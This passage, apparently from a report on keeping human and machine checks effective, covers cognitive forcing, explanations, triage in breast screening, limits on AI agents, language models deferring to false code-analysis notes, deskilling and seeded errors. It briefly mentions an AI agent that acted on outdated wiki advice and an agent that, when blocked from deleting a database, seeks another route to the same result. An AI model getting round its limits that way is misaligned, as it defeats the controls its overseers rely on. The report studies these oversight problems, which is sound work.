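Judging first therefore leaves a record of what the expert thought and, provided the expert makes a real effort, guarantees an unaided search. The expert can still drop a correct answer later. Judging first may also make the opposite error more likely, because an expert who has committed to a wrong answer may defend it. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians frequently dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions.

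The other drawback is the added time. In the aneurysm study, radiologists who looked at the marks first needed about a quarter less time per scan. A hospital that required an unaided reading first would lose that saving and also need time to compare the answers.

### Making acceptance harder

Judging first is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people so they think before accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where it takes the form of checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". In software it can be a delay, an extra click or a box where the user gives a reason.

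Buçinca and colleagues (2021) made the idea popular in AI research with an experiment reported in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75 percent of the pictures. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or answer first and then revise.

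| Share of workers who found the right ingredient | All pictures | Pictures where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though workers still did much worse than those without an AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. Workers rated them as more complex than the immediate suggestion. Those who liked their system best tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a company that chose a design by asking its users might choose badly.

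Forcing barely changed accuracy across all the pictures. The averages imply that it lowered accuracy from about 72 to 67 percent when the AI was right, which cancelled the gain when the AI was wrong. If people kept behaving this way, forcing would raise overall accuracy only with an AI that was wrong more than about 21 percent of the time. With an AI that was wrong 5 percent of the time, it would lower accuracy by about four points. Forcing could still be worthwhile for reactor welds, where accepting a false all-clear does far more harm than doubting a true one.

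Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatry with AI recommendations. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The heart-sound experiment also found no benefit among people with medical training. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, notes that some researchers have found forcing can worsen automation bias.

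One explanation is that a delay gives people time to think but doesn't guide their thinking. An inspector who waits 30 seconds for a list of flaws can spend the time studying the scan or reading email. Requiring people to give a reason has a similar weakness if an easy one is available, as "trust in AI" was for the residents.

The effect of extra effort also depends on which action requires it. Beck and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong figures when rejecting one meant entering a correction. Many inspection programs prompt for a comment only when the inspector overrules the software, so agreeing is the quickest way to finish. To discourage careless acceptance, the program would have to prompt for something specific when the inspector agrees, such as the echo that best supports the listed flaw.

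### Explanations and the cost of checking them

An explanation could make an AI's answer easier to check instead of harder to accept. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance if it makes a wrong answer easy to spot. This fits the results of five studies with 731 participants, summarised in *AI Watchdog*, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

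Suppose the power plant's software classifies an echo as a crack. If it displays the explanation "the shape of the echo is typical of cracks", the inspector has to evaluate the echo from the beginning to check this. If it instead displays three echoes from different probe angles, lined up on a drawing of the weld, the inspector can see in 20 seconds whether they come from the same point. In the earlier example of a machine that makes one error in 500 outputs, cutting the check from two minutes to 20 seconds would lower the break-even loss from 1,250 minutes to about 210.

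An explanation that people can't easily test may do harm by making a wrong answer seem better supported. Steyvers and colleagues found this effect with longer explanations. But leaving out part of an explanation doesn't necessarily help. *AI Watchdog* reports that showing part of the AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers, but by less than showing all of it.

A heat map shows which pixels influenced the software, but not whether the software interpreted them correctly. It looks easy to check because the expert can see at once whether the coloured area covers the right part of the image. However, a map centred on a wrist bone is equally compatible with "fracture" and "no fracture", so the expert still has to decide what the bone shows.

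In the radiography study, the heat map reduced accuracy on abnormal examinations from 65.9 to 57.6 percent, averaged over students and radiographers. Accuracy rose to 72.4 percent after the AI's written diagnosis. Students' accuracy fell the most, from 63.3 to 50.7 percent, and was still below its starting point after the diagnosis. Some may have taken a faint or misplaced patch of colour to mean the bone was healthy, though Rainey and colleagues did not test this. The maps came from a poor model, so maps from a better model might have helped.

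The AI's percentage was no safeguard. It was 99.3 percent confident in one wrong diagnosis of an abnormal examination.

Even a good explanation covers only what the software reports. If the software lists six flaws and misses a seventh, the inspector can check its reasons for the six but has none to check for the seventh. Explanations therefore mainly help prevent commission errors.

They also tend to justify only a single answer. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticizes forcing designs for this too, because the information they provide still concerns only the machine's decision. The paper proposes building support around the hypotheses a person is considering. For the weld, the software would show the evidence for a crack beside the evidence for a harmless echo from the weld's shape. This would address the problem of testing only the proposed grade, but it would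 give the inspector more to read, and the proposal alone does not show that people would make better decisions.

### Leaving the clear cases to the machine

In the designs described so far, the expert still judges every case. Under abstention, software decides the high-confidence cases and passes the rest to a person. Triage is a broader term that can also mean giving some cases more human attention than others.

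Abstention catches an error only when the software's confidence in that item is low. In the earlier example of 1,000 graded items, passing on the 100 with the lower confidence figure would bring 15 or 16 of the 20 errors to an expert. No expert would see the other four or five, because the software gave those items the higher confidence figure. A new surface coating or an unfamiliar scanner could multiply these high-confidence errors without increasing the number of items passed on.

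MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, used a more cautious form of triage in which radiologists still read every examination. Software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes how one radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. About 90 percent of examinations had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The software also marked suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

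Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, compared detection and workload in an AI group and a comparison group of about 53,000 women each. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44 percent fewer than the 109,692 in the comparison group. They found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the comparison group. Recalls were slightly higher in the AI group, at 1,110 compared with 1,027, but the number of false alarms per woman was practically the same.

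Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's final results, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group. The researchers had set out to show that the rate with AI was at most 20 percent higher than without it. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the trial met its aim.

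The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "Fewer missed cancer cases", but the counts were 82 with AI and 93 without, and chance could easily explain the difference. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these differences only as description.

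The trial's sensitivity figures, 80.5 and 73.8 percent, need some care for the same reason. They come from the formula

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

which gives 338/420 with AI and 262/355 without it. Most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, not from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of those 76 would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may have spared some women harsher treatment, while others may have had cancers that would never have harmed them. A two-year follow-up can't separate the two.

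MASAI also tested triage and marks together. AI-STREAM, a Korean study, suggests that the marks may account for part of the gain. It had no triage between one and two readers, and its single readers detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which reports these results, advises against averaging the trials because they were designed to answer different questions.

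### Fewer and harder cases

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes ordinary screen reading as going through hundreds of images a week, most of them without cancer. Triage changes that mix. In the study of different software versions, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87 percent of screen-detected cancers but only 45 percent of interval cancers.

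Suppose 10,000 women attend, and ordinary reading would find 60 cancers and miss 18 that appear before the next screening. If a tenth of the examinations get the top score, those 1,000 will contain about 60 cancers, or one in 17. The other 9,000 will contain about 18, or one in 500. Ordinary reading would have missed 10 of those 18, and some of those 10 would have been invisible at the time of the examination.

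The single reader of the low-scoring examinations therefore has an unusually difficult search, for cancers that are rare and often faint. If the reader knows that the software gave an examination a low score, that is a further reason to pass it quickly. Readers of the top-scoring examinations, by contrast, see cancer often enough to keep expecting it, and they have reason to recall a woman on weaker evidence than before. MASAI's results indicate that the arrangement worked overall despite the difficulty of reading the low-scoring group, but they don't show how many visible cancers the single readers missed in that group.

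If the machine handles the clear cases entirely, the expert's hours also change. Suppose 90 cases in 100 are clear and take 30 seconds each, while 10 are doubtful and take three minutes each. The whole set takes 75 minutes. Removing the clear cases cuts the number of cases by 90 percent but the time by only 60 percent. The old average was 45 seconds per case, so a manager who kept that as the time allowed per case would give the expert a quarter of the time the doubtful cases need.

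An expert's record will also look worse. An inspector who is right about 98 percent of clear echoes and 75 percent of doubtful ones scores almost 96 percent on the old mixture. With only the doubtful echoes left, the same inspector scores 75 percent without having lost any skill. The employer has to compare that score with other people's results on the same kind of case. The inspector also loses the easy cases that used to provide a rest and a reminder of what a sound weld looks like.

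### Replacing routine approval

Triage reduces the number of cases a person has to judge. Some technology companies want to stop asking people for routine approval at all, especially of actions by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as changing a database. In 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argued that people who repeatedly approve such actions do it well at first, then acceptably, and soon poorly. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that he compared them to a new emergency-room nurse, who responds to every alarm at first but becomes less responsive after weeks of false alarms.

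Brandwine proposed three layers of automatic limits. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and further rules restrict the agent to what its current task needs. Every agent has its own identity in the logs, and the person who deployed it remains responsible for what it does. IBM has made a related complaint that using a human approver can become "liability laundering". El Español's *Los expertos coinciden* explains that companies can use the approver to shift legal responsibility for software failures.

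The argument is consistent with the research on learned carelessness, and automatic limits have the advantage of applying to the ten-thousandth action exactly as they did to the first. But Brandwine was speaking from experience and offered no measurements of how quickly approvers' performance declines or how many bad actions the limits stop. He acknowledged that none of the layers is foolproof, and an agent that can't delete a database may look for another way to get the same result.

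Amazon also still uses human review. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the company added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after an incident involving advice that an AI agent took from an outdated internal wiki. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, still explains how to pause an agent until a person approves its next step. These practices fit Brandwine's case if people review a few risky changes and leave the routine ones to rules.

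Inspection software could enforce similar limits. A program could block the release of a shaft whose reading falls inside the guard band, or reject an ultrasonic recording in which the probe lost contact with the weld. People do such checks badly because the work is dull, but a computer can do them every time. However, somebody has to think of the rule first. A simple limit would have caught the matt coating that made the camera system read 0.006 mm low only if an engineer had already listed the surfaces on which the system was valid.

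### A machine as the second checker

A second machine might catch faults that nobody can write a rule for. Its value, like a human checker's, depends on how likely it is to miss a fault that the first machine has missed. If it starts from the first machine's answer, it may repeat the error.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested this with language models that looked for security flaws in code. Each model received a piece of code with notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or that a present check was missing (a false alarm). The study covered 916 pairs of flawed and repaired functions and eleven model configurations from four companies.

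False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. One model, deepseek-chat, could usually expose a false assurance but often didn't check it in an ordinary audit. In those audits, it disputed 80 percent of the false alarms but only 28 percent of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79 percent of the false claims in the alarm notes and 76 percent of those in the assurance notes.

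Radiologists also seem to reject false marks more easily than they notice missing ones, but the cause may be different in language models. For example, the models' training may encourage agreement, and proving that a check is absent can be harder than finding one that is present. One model did not show this pattern. It flagged almost everything as flawed, and neither kind of false note changed its answers.

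Liu and Gao tried several remedies. Telling deepseek-chat to treat assurances as claims to verify raised its accuracy under false assurances from 64 to 82 percent, but on new code the gain shrank to 7 points, which could have been due to chance. Having the model judge the code before seeing the notes added only about 5 points. A separate verification step worked better. The model first checked every note against the code, then received a list of the claims that the code contradicted. Accuracy rose from 54 to 66 percent on code held back for the test. A second model gained 6 points, which could have been due to chance. The method also doubles the number of requests to the model.

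Breast screening offers better evidence for machines that judge separately. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, software read mammograms independently, and the radiologists did not see its results until they had finished their own search. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that examinations above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected them. One radiologist plus the software detected 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists, enough to show that the pairing was not meaningfully worse. If the software failed to mark a cancer, that could not influence the radiologists' search. They could still defer to the software in the discussion, so this arrangement protects the search better than the final decision.

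### The designs compared

| Design | Error it targets | Main cost or weakness | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judges first | Omission errors from a narrowed search; copied grades and values | A full unaided reading of every case | Weak: people still switch to wrong answers, and a small randomised test found no benefit |
| Delay, extra click or required reason | Commission errors from quick acceptance | Slower work and more rejection of right answers | Mixed: a benefit among online workers, none in two later tests |
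| Explanation that is cheap to check | Commission errors | No help with faults the machine left out | Moderate, mostly from outside expert inspection |
| Heat map | Commission errors | Shows where the software looked, not whether it was right | Weak: one study found harm on abnormal X-rays |
| Triage in which people still read everything | Omission errors, by giving risky cases more attention | Rare and faint faults among the low-scoring cases | Strong for breast screening, where a large randomised trial tested triage and marks together |
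| Abstention, with no human reading of clear cases | Errors on cases the machine finds doubtful | Confident errors reach nobody | Limited: MASAI did not test it |
| Automatic limits | Known dangerous actions or values that a bored approver would pass | Misses whatever nobody anticipated | Weak: mainly practitioners' experience |
| Second machine that sees the first one's output | Both omission and commission errors | Accepts false assurances unless it verifies them separately | Moderate for the weakness, limited for the remedy |
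| Second machine that judges separately | Omission errors | More cases to discuss | Good in breast screening, little elsewhere |

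## Keeping experts able to catch the machine's errors

Triage, delays and better explanations all rely on experts still being able to recognise an error when they look carefully. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, gave reasons to doubt this ability in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate the tasks they can and leave people with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People used to learn both skills by running the process themselves, and automation removes that practice.

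An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments. After months of only monitoring, the same person may overshoot repeatedly and be unable to tell whether the plant is faulty or their own control is clumsy. Their skill has declined by the time they take over, yet the task is harder than usual because something has already gone wrong. Their knowledge also fades, because people retrieve what they use often and build this kind of understanding mainly by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in training.

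Her examples came from process plants and flight decks, where an operator may have only seconds or minutes to act. An inspector reading a weld recording has no process to stabilise and can take longer. But inspectors also rely on experience, and they recognise a faint crack partly because they have seen many harmless echoes. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, makes the same argument about pathologists who classify bone marrow cells. If software takes over the routine cells, pathologists will see less of the normal range and may become worse at noticing the software's mistakes. Gitau does not provide measurements of this effect.

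### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

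*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and then used it on randomly chosen days. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. It excludes the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, to give people time to get used to the tool. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

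The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients (226 of 795) before the tool arrived and 22.4 percent (145 of 648) afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points had a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 and remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Advanced adenomas are the most likely to become cancer. The number found per colonoscopy barely changed, but they were too rare for a small decline to show.

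### Other explanations for the fall

The mix of patients may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the busier endoscopists may have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long each inspection took, and didn't know why 37 percent of the patients had been examined. Sánchez adds that seasonal variation could have contributed.

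Regression to the mean is another possibility, since some of the initial rates may have been high by chance and would have fallen anyway. Rates fell by 12.1 and 8.4 points at the two centres that started highest, and by 3.8 and 0.8 points at the other two.

Detection also fell in the colonoscopies done with AI, which raises a further doubt. Endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before they had any AI, and in 25.3 percent of the patients they examined with AI in the later period. Randomised trials had found that such tools raise detection by about 8 points on average, so if the only change had been that endoscopists did worse without the tool, their results with it should have been better than before. A decline in both groups suggests a cause that affected every colonoscopy, such as a change in the mix of patients, though the difference between 28.4 and 25.3 percent could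 be due to chance.

Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently. They suggest that exposure to AI may also have lowered the unaided results in earlier trials, which would have made AI look more helpful than it was. That is possible, but it assumes that AI caused the fall in Poland.

Even if AI caused the decline, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. The researchers dismiss the effect of time, arguing that experienced endoscopists' skills are unlikely to change much in a few months. If so, AI is also unlikely to have eroded those skills that quickly. The analysis includes only about 39 AI-assisted colonoscopies per endoscopist, though they also performed others that it excluded. Reduced effort is a more plausible explanation. The researchers suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists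 moved their eyes less when the AI was on.

### Later studies found no lasting loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp at least 5 mm across, because this did not require laboratory results.

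| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Detection did not change significantly in either group between the first and last phases, after adjustment for differences between patients. In the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp at the end were 0.93 times those at the start (95 percent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding figure in Poland was 0.69, which is below this interval, so a fall that large looks unlikely here, although the two studies used different measures.

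Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish fall could therefore be a temporary effect of switching back and forth. The Norwegian trial was also a weak test for experienced endoscopists, because the AI hadn't helped them and they may never have relied on it. Three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

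In another study, endoscopists switched between rooms with and without AI for three years and showed no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at a single centre with AI in half of its rooms. In the rooms without it, endoscopists who had started with high detection rates improved over time, and the others showed no significant change. This is reassuring, but ordinary learning over three years could have hidden some harm. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

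### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Before-and-after comparisons can detect the loss of a skill, but not the failure to acquire one. Suppose a trainee who reads scans unaided improves from finding 60 percent of faults to finding 80 percent over two years. Another trainee reads with software from the start and improves from 60 to 70 percent when tested without it. The second trainee's own scores show a 10-point gain, so detecting the 10-point shortfall requires a comparison with the first trainee.

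None of the colonoscopy studies made that comparison. Okumura and colleagues excluded novices. The inexperienced Norwegians had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. No similar group worked without AI over the same period, so the trial can't show whether the Norwegians would have learned more without it.

An inspector who is out of practice may need only a refresher, but one who never learned to read the raw recording needs to be taught. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. An employer might see no decline in skill for years. If one in 20 of the original inspectors retires each year and the replacements learn only with the software, after ten years half of the staff will never have worked without it.

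### Projecting weapons into real luggage

Airports give screeners regular practice at finding threats they almost never encounter. In threat image projection (TIP), software selects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb and merges it into the X-ray scan of a real passenger's bag. The software chooses the threat's position and angle, and adjusts colour and brightness to suit the objects that overlap. The screener sees the combined image in the normal flow of bags and decides whether it contains a threat. The system then gives feedback on the decision and records the result.

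TIP makes threats less rare, which should reduce the prevalence effect, and it gives screeners feedback on their performance. It also gives the airport a hit rate for each screener. Under EU rules, many airports must retrain screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum, and those screeners must pass a test before returning to work.

The evidence that threat image projection (TIP) improves the detection of real threats is mostly indirect. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) bases the case for TIP on research into rare targets, feedback and motivation. The study itself measured realism. Screeners at the airport studied detected 88 percent of the projected threats, but the study did not compare them with screeners who worked without TIP.

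The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images, deliberately including extra images that screeners had missed. After correcting for this, they found that 24 percent of images had visible artefacts. The weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, lay at an odd angle, or appeared to float. Another 26 percent, some of which also had artefacts, showed unrealistic scenarios, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. In total, 34 percent had at least one of the two problems. The problems were much more common when the software had projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray (65 percent) than onto a bag (8 percent).

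Screeners at work probably notice fewer of these problems than the raters did, because the raters had an hour-long introduction to artefacts, knew that every image contained a projected threat, and could display a frame around it. But even occasional recognition could inflate the hit rate. If screeners detected 98 percent of the threats in the unrealistic third of images and 83 percent in the rest, their overall hit rate would be 88 percent, five points higher than their rate for realistic threats.

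More realistic images would also make the test harder. Among threats projected onto bags, both problems were less common when other objects covered the threat or the bag was cluttered. An airport's hit rate could therefore fall after it replaced its least realistic images, even if its screeners were as good as before.

### Virtual cracks and immediate feedback

Weld inspectors seldom learn whether they missed anything. Virkkunen, Haapalainen and colleagues argue in *Effect of Feedback and Variation on Inspection Reliability* (2017) that this keeps inspectors from improving. They say inspectors need to understand how flaws produce signals, see enough varied examples, and find out which of their judgements were right. They cite earlier evidence that ordinary work experience did not make inspectors more reliable.

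To give trainees feedback, the researchers scanned a welded steel tube with three real cracks. They extracted the cracks' ultrasonic signals and inserted them at random places in crack-free data from the same tube. They changed the signals' strength to imitate cracks of other sizes. Trainees clicked on suspected cracks in 150 images, many of which had none. A program then estimated, with 95 percent confidence, the smallest crack that each trainee would detect at least 90 percent of the time.

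Nine trainees on an advanced inspection course took the test at the start and end of a week. In between, one group practised with the same program, and the other used a version that showed their hits, misses and false calls after each image. The researchers excluded one trainee who made 1,290 false calls, leaving four in each group. Three of the four who received feedback improved markedly. The fourth found more small cracks but still missed some large ones.

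The four trainees with feedback also completed more full exercises than the four without (13 in total, compared with five), so repetition could explain some or all of the improvement. The experiment didn't test the value of variation either, because both groups saw the same variety of flaws. Its clearest contribution is practical, since it shows that a computer can produce realistic exercises from a few real cracks and mark the trainees' work immediately.

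### Seeding the object or the machine's output

Virtual cracks and projected weapons are faults seeded in an object or its image to test whether a person can find them. If inspection software runs first, however, it will usually list the seeded fault, and the person only has to confirm it. With software that finds 95 percent of faults, a supervisor would have to seed 1,000 to test the inspector on about 50 that the software missed.

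To test whether the inspector checks the software, the supervisor has to change its output. The supervisor can test for omission errors by deleting a flaw that the software correctly listed before giving the inspector the list. Testing for commission errors requires adding a flaw that does not exist or giving a real one the wrong size. Bertović did all of these in her experiment with trainees. At a real plant, every change would have to be undone before anyone used the report.

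Deleted entries can still overstate how well inspectors perform, because flaws the software found tend to be easier than the ones it misses. In section one's example, nine flaws in ten were easy, and the inspector missed 5 percent of the easy ones and 55 percent of the hard ones. That inspector would catch 92 percent of flaws deleted at random from the software's lists, but only 54 percent of those the software had missed. A fairer test would use flaws that the software missed and somebody found later.

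Seeding works differently for measured values, which an inspector can't check by eye. Altering the number the camera system displays would test whether the inspector measures some shafts with a micrometer, as the procedure may require. Running a coated shaft of known size through the system would test the camera. A factory needs both tests, because even an inspector who makes every required check can be using a faulty system between checks.

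### What fifty seeded errors can show

If a machine makes one error in 2,000 items and a checker sees 100 items a day, the checker encounters an error about once every 20 working days. Seeding errors in 1 percent of items adds one a day. The checker would then encounter 50 seeded errors in 50 working days, or ten weeks. Encountering 50 natural errors would take 1,000 working days, about four years, and nobody would know about the ones the checker had missed.

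Suppose the checker catches 45 of the 50. The estimated catch rate, p, is 90 percent, but another 50 errors might give a different result. A common formula for the 95 percent confidence interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where n is the number of seeded errors and z is 1.96. For 45 out of 50, the interval runs from about 79 to 96 percent. The checker may therefore be missing one seeded error in five or only one in 25.

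Ten weeks of results are too few to rank people. If a colleague catches 40 of 50, the difference of 10 percentage points could easily be due to chance. A strict pass mark would also be unfair, because a checker who catches 85 percent of such errors in the long run would have about a 12 percent chance of scoring below 80 percent on any set of 50. A manager could combine the results of ten similar checkers. If they caught 450 of 500 seeded errors, the interval would narrow to between 87 and 92 percent, which is precise enough to show whether a new way of working had made a substantial difference.

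Seeded errors should arrive unpredictably. If there were exactly one a day, a checker who caught it at ten in the morning could relax until the next day. If each of 100 daily items instead has a 1 percent chance of containing a seeded error, 37 percent of days will have none and 26 percent will have two or more.

### False alarms, distrust and recognisable seeds

People who expect seeded errors may start to see errors where there are none. Suppose seeding raises the share of real errors that a checker catches from 30 to 80 percent, but also raises the share of correct outputs that the checker wrongly changes from 1 to 2 percent. If the checker reviews 100 outputs a day and a real error occurs every 20 days, then over 40 days the checker will catch one more real error and make about 40 more wrong changes. If each wrong change takes an hour to fix, seeding is worthwhile only if catching that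 one error is worth at least a week's work.

A hit rate alone does not measure false alarms. A screener can raise their TIP score by reporting more bags, and the trainee with 1,290 false calls must have clicked on many real cracks. Employers need to record false alarms on untouched items too, which also lets them distinguish better detection from a lower threshold for reporting.

Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Seeded errors could have the same effect. If a machine is wrong once in 2,000 items and 20 errors are seeded for every real one, a checker may conclude that it is wrong about once in 95. The checker might then reject good output or do the whole job without the machine's help. Bainbridge describes a study in which performance was worse with a computer aid, because operators made the decisions themselves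 anyway and had the extra work of checking the computer.

Prompt feedback should limit the distrust that seeded errors cause. If the program identifies each seeded error as soon as the checker has responded, and the employer publishes the machine's actual error rate, checkers can distinguish seeded errors from the machine's own. If they miss a seeded error, they can also correct it while the evidence is still on the screen.

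However, feedback also teaches people what seeds look like. Airport screeners already recognise some projected threats, and an inspector might learn that a deleted flaw leaves a gap in the list's numbering. The catch rate would then rise without any improvement on real errors. Someone who knows the work should check the seeds for such clues before they are used, and the employer should replace the seeds regularly.

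### Experiencing failures in training

Trainees can also encounter the machine's errors before they start work. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process using an aid that diagnosed faults. For some of them the aid failed during training, while others were only warned that it could fail. Later, those who had seen it fail checked more of the information they needed to verify its diagnoses, but still not all of it.

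This fits the poor record of warnings and general courses, such as the 20-hour course on AI that did not stop doctors from following planted errors. But the experiment was small and measured behaviour soon after training. An inspector who sees five errors in a course and then months of correct output may gradually go back to checking less. Planting errors in routine work could maintain the effect by giving inspectors more experience of failure.

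Training can include only failures that somebody has anticipated. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems, with practice on rare events known to the trainer but not to the trainee. A weld inspector who has only memorised examples of the software's past mistakes will be poorly prepared for a new one, so training might also teach the inspector to check the raw recording for signs that the probe has lost contact, or to ask whether the part differs from those on which the software was tested.

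### Unaided work and blind re-inspection

Bainbridge's most direct remedy was to have operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. An inspector could similarly evaluate some recordings without the software's list. If a full evaluation takes an hour and checking a list takes ten minutes, 20 recordings take 200 minutes with the software. Evaluating one of the 20 without the software's list raises the total to 250 minutes, a 25% increase.

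The colonoscopy studies suggest that unaided work alone may not be enough to preserve skill. The Polish endoscopists did 47 percent of their later colonoscopies without AI, far more unaided work than most employers would schedule, yet their detection rate in those colonoscopies fell. The endoscopists in the three-year study also split their work between rooms with and without AI, but their unaided detection did not fall. Neither study varied the amount of unaided work, so they can't show how much an expert needs.

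Feedback may matter more than the number of hours of unaided practice. An endoscopist who misses an adenoma without AI usually won't find out. But an inspector who finishes an unaided evaluation can compare it with the software's list and examine every disagreement. This is the same as judging before seeing the software's output, but on only a sample of the work. It also gives the employer a regular measure of unaided performance, which could reveal a gradual decline, or a new inspector who isn't learning, early enough to act.

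Unlike seeded errors and practice recordings, which are artificial, blind re-inspection uses ordinary work that the plant has already approved. A second inspector evaluates a sample of recordings without seeing the software's list or the first inspector's decision. Suppose the software and the first inspector reported 57 real flaws in the sample, and the second inspector finds 48 of those, or 84 percent, plus two that nobody had reported. If the second inspector also found 84 percent of the unreported flaws, the sample contained 2 / 0.84, or between two and three, unreported flaws.

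That estimate is probably too low, because flaws that the software and one inspector missed are likely to be harder for the next inspector to find too. Blind re-inspection also takes a lot of work where flaws are rare. If one approved item in 2,000 contains a missed flaw, the second inspector has to examine 2,000 items on average to encounter one, and may miss it. A plant can reduce the work by concentrating re-inspection on the recordings where a missed flaw would be most dangerous. It should also include some recordings chosen at random, since only those can reveal errors where nobody expected them.
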